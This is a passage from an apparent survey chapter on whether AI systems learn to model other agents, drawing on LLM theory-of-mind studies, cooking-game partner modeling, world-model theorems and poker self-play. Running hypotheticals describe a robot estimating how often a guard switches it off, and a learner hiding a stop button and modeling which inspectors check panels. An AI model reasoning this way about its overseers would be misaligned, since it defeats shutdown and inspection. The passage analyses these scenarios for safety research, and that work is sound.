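|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unaltered | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, belief direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, unaltered | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek, belief direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Without steering, Mistral mostly answered as if every character knew the facts. Steering doubled its score on questions about characters who had missed the change and modestly lowered its score elsewhere. It also nearly doubled the share of stories Mistral got right in both versions. The evidence from DeepSeek is weaker. Its answers about mistaken characters improved a great deal, but it got both versions of a story right barely more often than before.

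Zhu and colleagues also tested the same directions on the question of what the character will do next. Mistral's score on characters who had missed the change rose from 30% to 40%. The effect is small, but it is the kind of evidence we would need from the warehouse robot, that editing a belief changes the behaviour the network predicts from it. It doesn't show that the model represents beliefs in general, because what Noor believes about the milk is also what she last saw in the pitcher, and a record of what each character last saw would produce the same results.

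### How a model retrieves a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole path from story to answer, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. A typical story has Bob fill an opaque bottle with beer, after which Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee". Asked what Bob believes it contains, it should answer "unknown". The researchers found that the model reaches its answer in four steps:

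1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks of the character and container that go with that drink, here the second of each.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their marks to find the matching drink and fetches that drink's own mark, "second".
4. It uses this mark to fetch the word "coffee".

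Prakash and colleagues call each fetch a lookback. Their best evidence comes from activation patching between two stories. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea". The researchers ran the model on this story and copied its activity at the last word of the prompt into the run on the original story. When they copied the activity from beyond layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the activity held the word itself. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The copied activity had carried only the mark "first", and the original run had used it to fetch the first drink in the original story. A model that had memorized how such stories end would not be expected to make this error.

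If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model also forms a marker for this relation and later uses it to bring Carla's information into its answer about Bob. When the researchers copied the activity at that sentence, in layers 10 to 23, from a story in which Bob could observe Carla into one in which he couldn't, the answer changed from "unknown" to the correct drink. They could not establish exactly what the marker retrieves.

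This procedure is systematic and works for any pair of names. But the four steps would work equally well for tracking who poured what into which container, and Prakash and colleagues connect them to research on how models keep track of objects. Only the visibility step is specific to what a character knows, and the story states outright who can see whom. Bob is also ignorant in these stories rather than mistaken. The researchers found the same mechanism in the stories that Zhu and colleagues used, some of which include mistaken characters. However, they analysed only questions that the models answered correctly, so the mechanism doesn't explain the models' errors.

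### Whether one mechanism serves many tasks

A concept of an agent should be useful outside puzzles about hidden objects, including in pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond their literal words. For example, a friend asked about a play may say that the costumes were nice. Working out that the friend disliked the play seems to require inferring something about the friend's intentions.

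In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use the same machinery to answer theory-of-mind and pragmatic questions. They gave 48 models 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatic ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other (r = 0.68). A generally capable model would do well on both, so the researchers also tried to predict the pragmatic scores from standard language tests. Theory-of-mind scores predicted them better. Language ability alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but general reasoning ability could still account for much of the correlation.

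Tsvilodub and colleagues used a method from brain imaging to look for a theory-of-mind subnetwork inside language models. One of their comparisons was between stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated pictures, the same contrast as in the Polaroid version of the Sally-Anne test. They took the units whose activity differed most between the two as candidates for the subnetwork and tested whether pragmatic tasks also depended on them. They describe the results as suggestive evidence that theory of mind and pragmatics share machinery. Earlier work with far fewer stories had found no strong sign of such a subnetwork.

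Research on video points the other way. *Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) probed models that received first-person video and answered questions about the camera wearer's goals, beliefs and next actions. The activity that separated right answers from wrong ones was consistent within each type of question but differed between types. The probes detected whether an answer was correct, not what the wearer believed, so they provide only indirect evidence about belief representations.

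### Sensitivity to wording

A model with a stable concept of belief should be able to apply it however a prompt is phrased. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, asked GPT-4 how a human observer would interpret a robot's behaviour. The first results were encouraging, but adding uninformative context to the prompt lowered GPT-4's accuracy for all four types of behaviour. When another change required a new inference about the observer's beliefs, GPT-4 gave no correct responses in 19 of 20 cases.

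Some models newer than GPT-4 have failed on questions about agents whose beliefs are true. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on stories in which agents move between rooms and an object changes place. An agent sees the change only if its door is open. From written descriptions, GPT-4o correctly answered every question about agents that had missed the change, but only 14.2% of questions about agents that had seen it. Llama-3.3-70B scored 100% and 0%. Li and colleagues suspect that the models had learned the pattern of false-belief stories too well and applied it where nobody was mistaken. Both models would have received perfect marks on a test made up only of false-belief stories. Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 100% on both kinds of question.

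The internal representations are fragile too. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues report in their textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that representations of other people's beliefs improve with model size and instruction tuning but shift with the wording of the prompt. A probe that finds a belief under one phrasing may therefore miss it under another. They also report that frontier models now match people on many tests of theory of mind but remain brittle.

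### Playing well without tracking beliefs

Stories state who saw what, but a learner that faces an overseer has to infer the overseer's beliefs from behaviour while the overseer adapts. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested language models in a situation closer to the learner's, a repeated game of hide-and-seek. In each of a match's 50 rounds, both players choose between two hiding places, 0 and 1, at the same time. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the reverse holds for the hider.

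The opponents were programs, so their beliefs were known exactly. At each round $t$, an opponent had a belief $b_t$, its estimate of the probability that the model would choose 1. It used $b_t$ to compute $q_t$, the probability that it would choose 1 itself. The simplest opponent estimated how often the model chose each place. More sophisticated ones treated the model as a learner that was also forming expectations about them. Three control opponents had no beliefs. One chose at random with a fixed bias, one learned from its own rewards, and one repeated its choice after a win and switched after a loss.

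With this design, Xie and colleagues could score a model's play, its forecasts of $q_t$ and its reports of $b_t$ separately. A model can play well with poor forecasts because its choice depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 0.5. If the opponent will choose 1 with probability 0.9, the seeker should choose 1, and a forecast of 0.51 leads to the same choice as a forecast of 0.9. The researchers measured the mean squared error of the forecasts and belief reports, and compared it with that of a player that always answered 0.5. They used recorded matches for these measurements so that a model's own choices could not change the evidence it received.

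Training the small model Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves raised its average score per match against the most sophisticated opponent in training from −13.5 points to 2.3 as seeker, and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. A version that also practised naming the opponent's strategy and next move improved as well. This version's forecast error fell from 0.168 before training to 0.131, but always answering 0.5 would have given an error of 0.052. Its belief reports were also worse than the constant answer.

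Xie and colleagues then trained the model on $q_t$ directly. Its error fell to 0.010 when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings. On a new set of matches, removing the description raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. Further training with the description missing from half the examples reduced the error without it to 0.034, though forecasts for the simplest opponent got worse. After the same amount of further training with the description always present, the error without it was 0.049.

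The same gap appeared in GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. Given only the history of play, it reported the opponent's beliefs with an error of 0.027, about twice the error of 0.013 from always answering 0.5. Always answering 0.5 did well because the opponents' beliefs typically stayed within about 11 percentage points of it, while GPT-5.4's reports were typically off by about 16. Its reports may still have moved in the right direction, since an estimate that follows a belief but exaggerates its changes can have a larger error than a constant answer.

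Three controls help to locate the difficulty:

- Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's exact rules. It then calculated the opponent's next-move probability to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases, so the arithmetic was not the obstacle.
- They put the opponent's true belief into the prompt. GPT-5.4 now made the best choice in 52 of 54 cases, compared with 36 when it relied on its own estimate. Beliefs taken from other matches led to worse choices on average than its own estimates did, so the content of the belief mattered.
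- They trained a separate predictor on other matches and gave it the same histories as GPT-5.4. Its forecast error was 0.019, against 0.059 for GPT-5.4. The histories therefore contained enough information for much better forecasts, at least for a predictor with practice at this game.

GPT-5.4 was much better at using a supplied belief than at inferring one. The result comes from a single game with artificial opponents, and the tests with supplied beliefs covered only six matches.

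*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reported more favourable results for GPT-5. In a game where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect, GPT-5 earned about as much as human players. In rock-paper-scissors, it scored above the human average against opponents at three levels of sophistication and, unlike people, scored higher against the more sophisticated ones. Mathematical models of recursive reasoning, in which a player reasons about what the opponent expects, fitted GPT-5's choices better than simpler models.

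These results are strong evidence about play but weaker evidence about beliefs. Sohail and colleagues inferred GPT-5's beliefs by fitting models to its choices, and different internal processes can produce the same choices. Play can also improve without accurate predictions. When they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its average score rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were right less often than a coin toss would be.

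### Which level the evidence supports

Pretraining alone gives some models, such as the base version of OLMo 2, a modest ability to distinguish what a character knows from what is true. The effect of later training is less clear. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models with later training did somewhat better than base models, though model size had a larger effect. The probing, steering and patching experiments all used instruction-tuned models, so they cannot show how much of the internal mechanisms existed before that tuning. In hide-and-seek, training on good moves improved play, but belief reports remained less accurate than a constant guess.

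Besides estimates of traits, some language models contain an internal state that tracks what a character believes, even when the belief is false. Probes can read this state for characters and stories they were not trained on, and editing it changes the model's answers. These are the main signs of a concept of an agent. But the state may record only what a character last saw, it shifts with phrasing, and nobody has shown that a model uses it to work out the beliefs of a live opponent. The evidence supports a partial concept of an agent that works best when the text states what each person saw. GPT-5.4's successors may be better at inferring beliefs from behaviour alone.

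## Cooking-game agents that learn what their partners are good at

The models that predicted chess moves and text learned about people because people had produced both. A learner trained by reward needs only to score well, and whether that requires knowing anything about others depends on the task. Mon-Williams and colleagues examined this in a game where they could change the learner's abilities and keep nearly everything else the same.

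The game was Overcooked-AI, in which two cooks share a kitchen of at most five by five squares. They carry onions to a pot, cook them, ladle the soup into a bowl and deliver it. The learner controlled one cook, and trained networks that no longer changed controlled its partner. The learner also had an extra action that assigned the partner one of two jobs, filling the pot or serving the soup.

Partners differed in how long they had to wait between actions. Each had one waiting time for filling and another for serving, which the researchers drew at random from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 steps. The learner itself always waited 2 steps. It never received the partner's waiting times, but it could retain what it had observed, because its policy was a recurrent network. Such a network carries a list of numbers, here 128 of them, from each step to the next:

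$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is the learner's view of the kitchen at step $t$, and $h_t$ is its memory. The function $f$ stays fixed after training, so anything the learner learns about a new partner during an episode has to be in $h_t$.

Training lasted 15 million steps, and the learner received a reward for each soup delivered. For the first 5 million steps, it also received a shrinking bonus for putting onions in the pot and cooking the right ingredients, which helped it get started. It received no reward for predicting or describing its partner.

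### What the memory contained

Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this learner with the same kind of network trained with a single unchanging partner, and with a network that had no memory. In tests with new partners in five kitchens, the learner trained on varied partners delivered the most soup. It also matched partners more closely to the job they were faster at. But the new partners were not very different from the old ones, with waiting times of 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 steps, all within one step of a value from training.

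The researchers then trained linear probes to recover a partner's speed at one of the jobs from the learner's memory, averaged over the episode so far. At the start, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers, as expected, since the learner had seen nothing of its partner. Their accuracy rose as the episode went on.

Probe accuracy also rose for the learner trained with a single partner, although that learner had never needed to tell partners apart. As with the untrained chess network, some of the accuracy probably comes from traces that the partner's speed leaves in any record of recent events, so the differences between learners matter more than any one learner's accuracy. The probes were most accurate for the learner trained with varied partners.

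The most revealing comparison is with a learner that had a memory and varied partners but could not assign the partner's job. The researchers switched the job halfway through so that this learner could still observe both speeds. Its memory contained much less about those speeds than the main learner's did, and less even than that of the learner trained with only one partner. Observing many different partners was not enough without a way to use the information.

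Part of this gap may be due to the control learner having less evidence, since before the switch it had seen its partner do only one of the two jobs. But even in the last 50 steps, when the control had seen both jobs, two-dimensional maps of the learners' memories showed the least structure for the control. It is less clear why the single-partner learner did better than the control. Perhaps being able to assign jobs gave it some reason to track what its partner was doing.

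In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the learner's partner halfway through a 600-step episode. The first partner was fast at filling and slow at serving, and the second had the opposite strengths. Soup production fell after the change and then recovered. The first partner spent most of its time filling, and the second spent most of its time serving. The learner's memory came to resemble its memory in episodes where it had the second kind of partner throughout. Half of the learner's training episodes had included such a change, but it had to detect each change from behaviour alone.

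In a third experiment, the learner was "blind" to its partner, receiving only its own position, the direction it was facing and what it was holding. The partner's only job was to fill the pot, and partners varied in how often they acted at random. With new partners, blind learners trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory.

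The last figure is weak evidence of partner modeling, because a cook that can neither see the pot nor remember filling it will struggle with any partner. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is better evidence, but it comes from scores, not probes. Learners trained with erratic partners may have learned a routine that works despite them, without estimating how erratic each one is. If they do estimate this, they can use the estimate without any control over the partner, by filling the pot themselves when the partner is useless.

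### When knowing the partner pays

The control result is what one should expect from training by reward. Let $z$ be a hidden trait of the partner and $R(a,z)$ the expected reward for taking action $a$ with a partner of that kind. A learner that cannot tell partners apart can at best choose the action with the highest average reward. A learner that knows $z$ can choose the best action for each partner. The value of knowing is the difference:

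$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_a R(a,z)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_z\left[R(a,z)\right].$$

This is never negative, and it is zero whenever one action is best for every $z$.

Suppose half of all partners are faster at filling and half at serving. The kitchen produces 10 soups if the partner has its faster job and 4 if it has its slower one. A learner that cannot tell partners apart averages 7 soups, whichever job it assigns, which is 3 fewer than a learner that can tell them apart and gives each partner its faster job.

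Now suppose the partner always fills the pot and the learner chooses only its own job. If the learner serves, the kitchen produces 10 soups with a fast partner and 4 with a slow one. If it helps fill the pot, the kitchen produces 3 either way. The partner's speed still changes the output by 6 soups when the learner serves, but serving is always the better choice, so knowing the speed wouldn't help the learner produce more soups.

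Information about the partner's speed would still help a network trained to predict events in the second kitchen, because speed affects what happens next. Training by reward can include some prediction too. Mon-Williams and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, which also trains an estimate of future reward, and information about the partner's speed would improve that estimate. If the estimate and the policy use the same memory, this could explain some of the information in the control.

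While choosing the learner's speed, the researchers also found that a learner faster than the one in the main experiment learned a policy that did not depend on its partner's abilities. Presumably a very fast cook does best by doing most of the work itself.

The same condition limits opponent models that designers build in. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) trained learners to compete for food on a grid where each player could see only its surroundings. A separate network gave some learners a forecast of where the opponent was heading. The forecasts helped against opponents that were after the food, including one the learners had not met in training. They gave no advantage where food was plentiful, or against an opponent that simply chased the learner, since that opponent was always heading for the learner's own position. On one map, part of the benefit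 remained when the researchers blanked out the forecasts after training, so the forecasts had helped partly by making training more stable.

The machine-designing learner that puts the stop button behind a panel is in the same position as the control cook. If hiding the button works best whoever is on duty, training doesn't reward the learner for telling inspectors apart. But if some inspectors unscrew panels and others don't, the best layout depends on who is coming, and an estimate of the inspector helps the learner choose it.

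The cooking experiments provide good evidence that the learner estimates its partner's traits, but the evidence has gaps. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not intervene on the memory to see whether the partner's job would change, though they suggest copying a memory from one episode into another as future work. They also kept only the best of five training runs for each kitchen, so it is unclear how reliably such estimates form. All the experiments used one game, and the traits were speed and competence. No partner was ever mistaken about anything, so the experiments did not test whether the learner could represent a belief.

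### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

The cooks had a single goal. An agent with many goals will meet more situations in which a given fact changes the best action. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can query its policy can calculate how its environment works.

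The theorem describes an environment as a set of states. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. A world model, in this theorem, is a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on their error. Richens and colleagues make several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent has at least two actions.
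- The agent can see which state it is in.
- The probabilities do not change over time.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent's policy is deterministic and chooses an action based on the goal and the history so far. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

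The warehouse robot can again show how choices reveal probabilities. Each time it blocks the fire exit, the guard switches it off with probability 0.3, and someone later restarts it. An experimenter who doesn't know this probability offers the robot a choice of two goals. Both require it to block the exit 20 times. It achieves the first goal if the guard switches it off at most $r$ times, and the second if she switches it off more than $r$ times. The robot must start by turning left to pursue the first goal or right to pursue the second.

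The first goal has a 42% chance of success with $r = 5$ and a 61% chance with $r = 6$, so the best choice changes from turning right to turning left. The experimenter raises $r$ from 0 and notes where the robot changes direction. It changes at 6, so 6 is the median number of times the guard would switch it off, and 6 out of 20 gives the estimate 0.3. Similar questions about every other state, action and outcome would fill in the rest of the table.

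An imperfect agent may change direction a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat{p}$ the estimate, the theorem limits the error:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a probability of 0.3, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of depth 101 has an error of at most about 0.07. Making the goals four times as deep roughly halves this limit. For rare events, the limit is much looser relative to the probability. If the guard intervened once in a thousand times, the permitted error would be about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. So if people seldom intervene, an agent can meet the theorem's standard and still be badly wrong about how often they do.

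Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

An agent that optimizes only for the next step is an exception. It has to identify the action most likely to reach the goal immediately, but it doesn't need to know the probability of success. If action $a$ is better than action $b$, the chances could be 90% and 20%, or 3% and 2%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even a rough estimate of any of the probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is optimal. The agent might still contain a world model, but it doesn't need one to perform well at immediate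 goals.

The theorem doesn't cover an agent with only one long-term goal, such as the cook. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much the best policy for a single reward reveals about its environment. To an observer who initially knows nothing about an environment with $k$ states and $m$ actions, each of the $m^k$ policies that assign one action to each state is equally likely to be best. Learning which one is best therefore gives the observer $k \log_2 m$ bits of information. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities.

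If the agent had only one action, its policy would carry $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, however much its surroundings affected its reward. The control cook is a milder case, since it lost only the action that depended most on its partner. The calculation assumes that the agent sees the whole state and needs no memory, so it applies to the cook only as an analogy.

Real agents also fall short of the theorem's standard in a more basic way. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that no imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its goal and the current state can keep $\delta$ below any fixed limit short of total failure for goals of every depth. They therefore examine one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that isolate a particular transition, its policy must encode that transition's probability accurately, but it can be entirely wrong about others. A robot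 that passes the fire exit on every job might encode very precisely what the guard does there while encoding nothing accurate about what she does in the car park.

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy contains a world model in the sense that someone could calculate the model by querying the policy enough times. They do not show that the agent uses this model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

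### The good regulator theorem

An older result seems to reach a similar conclusion with far fewer demands on the agent. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to events $S$ in some system with actions $R$. Event and action together determine an outcome $Z$. The regulator is as good as possible if the outcomes are as predictable as possible, which means that their entropy is at a minimum:

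$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k) \log p(z_k).$$

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose a regulator responds to the same event in two ways, which lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two outcomes is more common overall, so the best regulator produces only one outcome for each event. Where several actions lead to that outcome, it can always use the same one without raising the entropy. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one action for each event. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from events to actions a model of the system.

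By this standard, a doorstop counts as a model of the wind, because the outcome never varies and its one "action" for every event counts as a mapping. Richens and colleagues also object that the regulator's policy could be constant. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some regulators do equally well without being models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex. Predictable outcomes also aren't necessarily good, since the outcomes of a heating system that always let the pipes freeze would have zero entropy.

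Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer. In Wentworth's version, the regulator first receives evidence about the system and can store only a summary of it. Later it receives more information, which determines what decision it faces. If any two different conclusions from the early evidence would call for different actions in at least one possible decision, then the smallest summary that always allows the best choice is equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's states, given that evidence.

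This is a more general form of the condition in the cooking game. The cook benefits from remembering what it sees of its partner early on because it later needs that information to decide which job to assign. Wentworth's result requires perfect decisions and the smallest possible memory, and training guarantees neither.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the broad scope of the original theorem but change what it means to have a model. They prove that if an agent can keep itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The beliefs may be trivial, as they would be for the doorstop, and another observer could attribute different ones, so this kind of theorem cannot be used to determine whether a particular network contains information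 about people. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is more useful here because it concerns probabilities that an agent's policy either encodes correctly or does not.

### People as part of the environment

In that theorem, people are part of the environment. Whether the maintenance robot should attempt the repair depends partly on how likely it is to find an engineer. If it chooses well across enough goals like this, its policy must encode that likelihood. A sufficiently general agent must therefore encode how people affect its plans, except where those effects are rare or irrelevant to the goals it is good at.

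But it need not represent these effects as the effects of people. A second warehouse might have no guard, but a faulty fuse that cuts the robot's power 30% of the time when the robot blocks the fire exit. If the states, actions and probabilities are otherwise the same, any policy does equally well in both warehouses. A robot could move between them without changing its behaviour, and no procedure that relies on its choices could tell which one it had trained in. The theorem guarantees only the probability, 0.3, which is the same for the guard and the fuse.

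Guards differ from fuses in richer environments because guards can be mistaken. Suppose a guard left the robot at dock A and doesn't know that a colleague has moved it. If the description of each state includes where she last saw the robot, a robot that is competent at enough goals must encode that she will probably go to dock A. A behaviour-reading rule would again be enough for this. For a network with limited capacity, a concept of an agent might be the most compact way to encode thousands of such probabilities. This is a reasonable guess about large networks, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

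Research on explicit models also suggests that information about others can be useful without resembling a description of them. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) compared several prediction targets for a network that models its opponents, including their next actions and the future state of the game. In some games, predicting the learner's own future rewards was most informative. A summary learned this way captures how the opponents will affect the learner's score and can leave out nearly everything else about them.

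The theorem also limits what can be concluded from the control cook, which encoded little about its partner because it had one goal and no way to use the information. If it had many goals, the partner's speed would matter for some of them, such as having a bowl ready when the soup is done, even if the cook still could not assign jobs. A designer who wants to keep a learner from learning about people by denying it influence over them would therefore also have to keep its goals narrow.

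The theorem's assumptions don't fit people very well. It excludes states from which the robot cannot return, but a person could dismantle the robot for good. It also assumes fixed probabilities, but an overseer who learns from experience changes them over time. Counting her memory as part of the state would make the probabilities fixed again, but then the robot would have to be able to see her memory.

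*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the requirement that the agent observes everything, and also allows it to act at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The extended theorem still defines success by what really happens, so an agent can achieve a goal even if its observations don't show that it has. Cifuentes notes that the conclusion can fail if success depends only on what the agent observes. In the extreme case, if every state looks the same, an agent can do perfectly on such goals without encoding anything about the world behind its observations. The machine-designing learner has nearly this kind of goal if its score is the reading on a production counter. It has to encode how its designs affect the reading, but it needs to encode the staff only as far as they affect the count.

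## Poker and driving programs trained without human data

The cooking-game learners formed estimates of their partners after training with many different ones. A program trained by self-play instead plays copies or past versions of itself, so it may never have observed a person before its first match against one. How much this matters depends largely on whether the program has to beat people or coordinate with them.

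### The minimax guarantee

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. A strategy is a rule that gives a probability for each possible action in every situation. Let $u(x,y)$ be the first player's average winnings when the first player uses strategy $x$ and the second uses $y$. The second player's average winnings are then $-u(x,y)$.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies $(x^*, y^*)$ such that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. For the second player, this means that

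$$-u(x^*, y) \le -u(x^*, y^*) \quad \text{for every } y,$$

and reversing the signs gives

$$u(x^*, y) \ge u(x^*, y^*) = v.$$

So a player who uses $x^*$ wins at least $v$ on average, whatever the opponent does. This is called the minimax guarantee. If the rules favour neither side, or the players take turns in each seat, $v$ is zero and the equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average. The guarantee covers opponents the player has never observed, because the derivation does not depend on how they choose $y$.

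In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move a third of the time. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss costs 1, and the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Equilibrium play earns 0 per round. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it earns

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times (-1) = 0.25.$$

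Always playing paper profits from the opponent's habit, but it gives up the guarantee, because an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round. If she has either kept the habit or switched to scissors, always playing paper is worthwhile only if the chance that she kept it is more than 80%.

Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out that equilibrium play is less passive in more complex games, where opponents can make choices that lose against an equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium player then profits without identifying the mistake.

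The guaranteed reward $v$ can also be very low. If the warehouse guard can cut the power to the whole building, $v$ may be the reward the robot gets for spending the night switched off. A robot that played its equilibrium strategy perfectly would get at least that much, but a competent guard would keep it from getting more.

### Libratus and Pluribus

The poker program Libratus applied this approach to two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The game has about $10^{161}$ decision points, too many to work through, so Brown and Sandholm (2017) built a smaller version that treated similar hands and similar bets as identical. Libratus then played this version against itself, beginning with random moves.

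After each simulated hand, the training algorithm compared what the program had won with what it would have won by acting differently. The difference is the regret for the action not taken, and the program becomes more likely to choose actions with more accumulated regret. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays rock against paper loses a point. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so the regret is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the most common version of the method, the program would next play scissors with probability two-thirds and paper with probability one-third. In a two-player zero-sum game, the program's average strategy over many rounds approaches an equilibrium.

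In the later betting rounds of a real match, Libratus calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand. As part of this calculation, it estimated how much the opponent could earn with each set of cards she might hold. Libratus therefore had an explicit model of an opponent as a player who would make the best possible use of her hidden cards, but the model contained nothing specific to people.

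In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in this form of poker. It beat each of them, winning an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (p = 0.0002). The big blind is a compulsory bet that one player makes before the deal.

The professionals did influence the program during the match. Each night, Libratus calculated responses to some of the opening-round bet sizes that they had used most and that its smaller version of the game handled worst. According to Brown and Sandholm, these repairs worked against any opponent, and Libratus made almost no attempt to exploit the four players' habits. The repairs also show that the guarantee applies only to the game the program has solved. An overseer can do things that the designers of a training simulation left out, and an equilibrium of the simulated game doesn't protect a learner against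 them.

Pluribus, the successor to Libratus, plays against up to five opponents at once. It also started from random play and used no human games. Its self-play took eight days on one 64-core server and cost about $144 at the prices of the time. When it plans ahead during a hand, it allows for each player switching to one of four strategies for the rest of the game. One is its own self-play strategy, and the other three are versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. It never adapts to its opponents' tendencies.

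Carnegie Mellon University, where Pluribus's designers worked, described two sets of matches. In the first, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In the second, two professionals separately played 5,000 hands each against five copies of Pluribus. Pluribus won by an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand in the first set and 32 thousandths in the second, according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em*. The first margin had a standard error of 25 thousandths, so it is much less certain than the result for Libratus. It is still a high rate of profit, about $480 per 100 hands according to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*.

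So a program can beat experts at a game of bluffing and hidden information without learning anything about people. The designers of both programs built in the exact rules and the idea of an opponent with private cards. Neither program needed information about how people depart from good play.

### Learning to exploit weak opponents

Programs like these play each hand without using information from earlier ones. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes a program that learns from earlier hands. One part of its network condenses each completed hand into a short list of numbers, and another combines these lists into a summary of the session so far. The rest of the network receives this summary along with the current cards and bets. The summary is close to an explicit model of the opponent because the designers added it for that purpose, but they gave it no training target that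 described the opponent.

AlphaExploitem also needed different training. In self-play, opponents improve together with the program, so self-play alone does little to teach it about crude mistakes. It therefore trained against strong past versions of itself, a wider range of its past versions, and a set of scripted weak players. These included a "maniac" that nearly always raised and a "folder" that nearly always gave up the hand.

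The researchers tested AlphaExploitem on Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, and Leduc hold'em, which uses six. To find out how much of its profit came from seeing past hands, they hid those hands from the trained network and tested it again. The table gives its average winnings in big blinds per hand.

| Game and opponents | Past hands visible | Past hands hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, weak players from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
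| Leduc, new weak players | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn, weak players from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn, new players | 0.10 | 0.03 |

About half of the profit in Leduc depended on the record of earlier hands. The network's weights did not change during a session, so anything it learned about an opponent in that time must have come from the record. This is good evidence that the network estimates an opponent's traits, and the results with new players suggest that the estimate captures general styles of play. As in the cooking game, training rewarded the estimate because the best action depended on it.

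How much safety AlphaExploitem gave up is less clear. It came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player, which Murgoci and colleagues offer as evidence that it remained fundamentally sound. But in rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper also breaks even against an equilibrium player, even though it is easy to exploit. A better test would use an opponent that studies the program and then changes its strategy. Nearly all the scripted players followed fixed strategies, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure performance against changing ones. They also did not test the program against people, and full Texas hold'em is far more complex than either game they used.

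### Why the guarantee fails when players must coordinate

The minimax guarantee depends on one player's loss being the other's gain. If a poker opponent departs from the equilibrium, the program does at least as well as before, but on a road, another driver's mistake may injure everyone involved.

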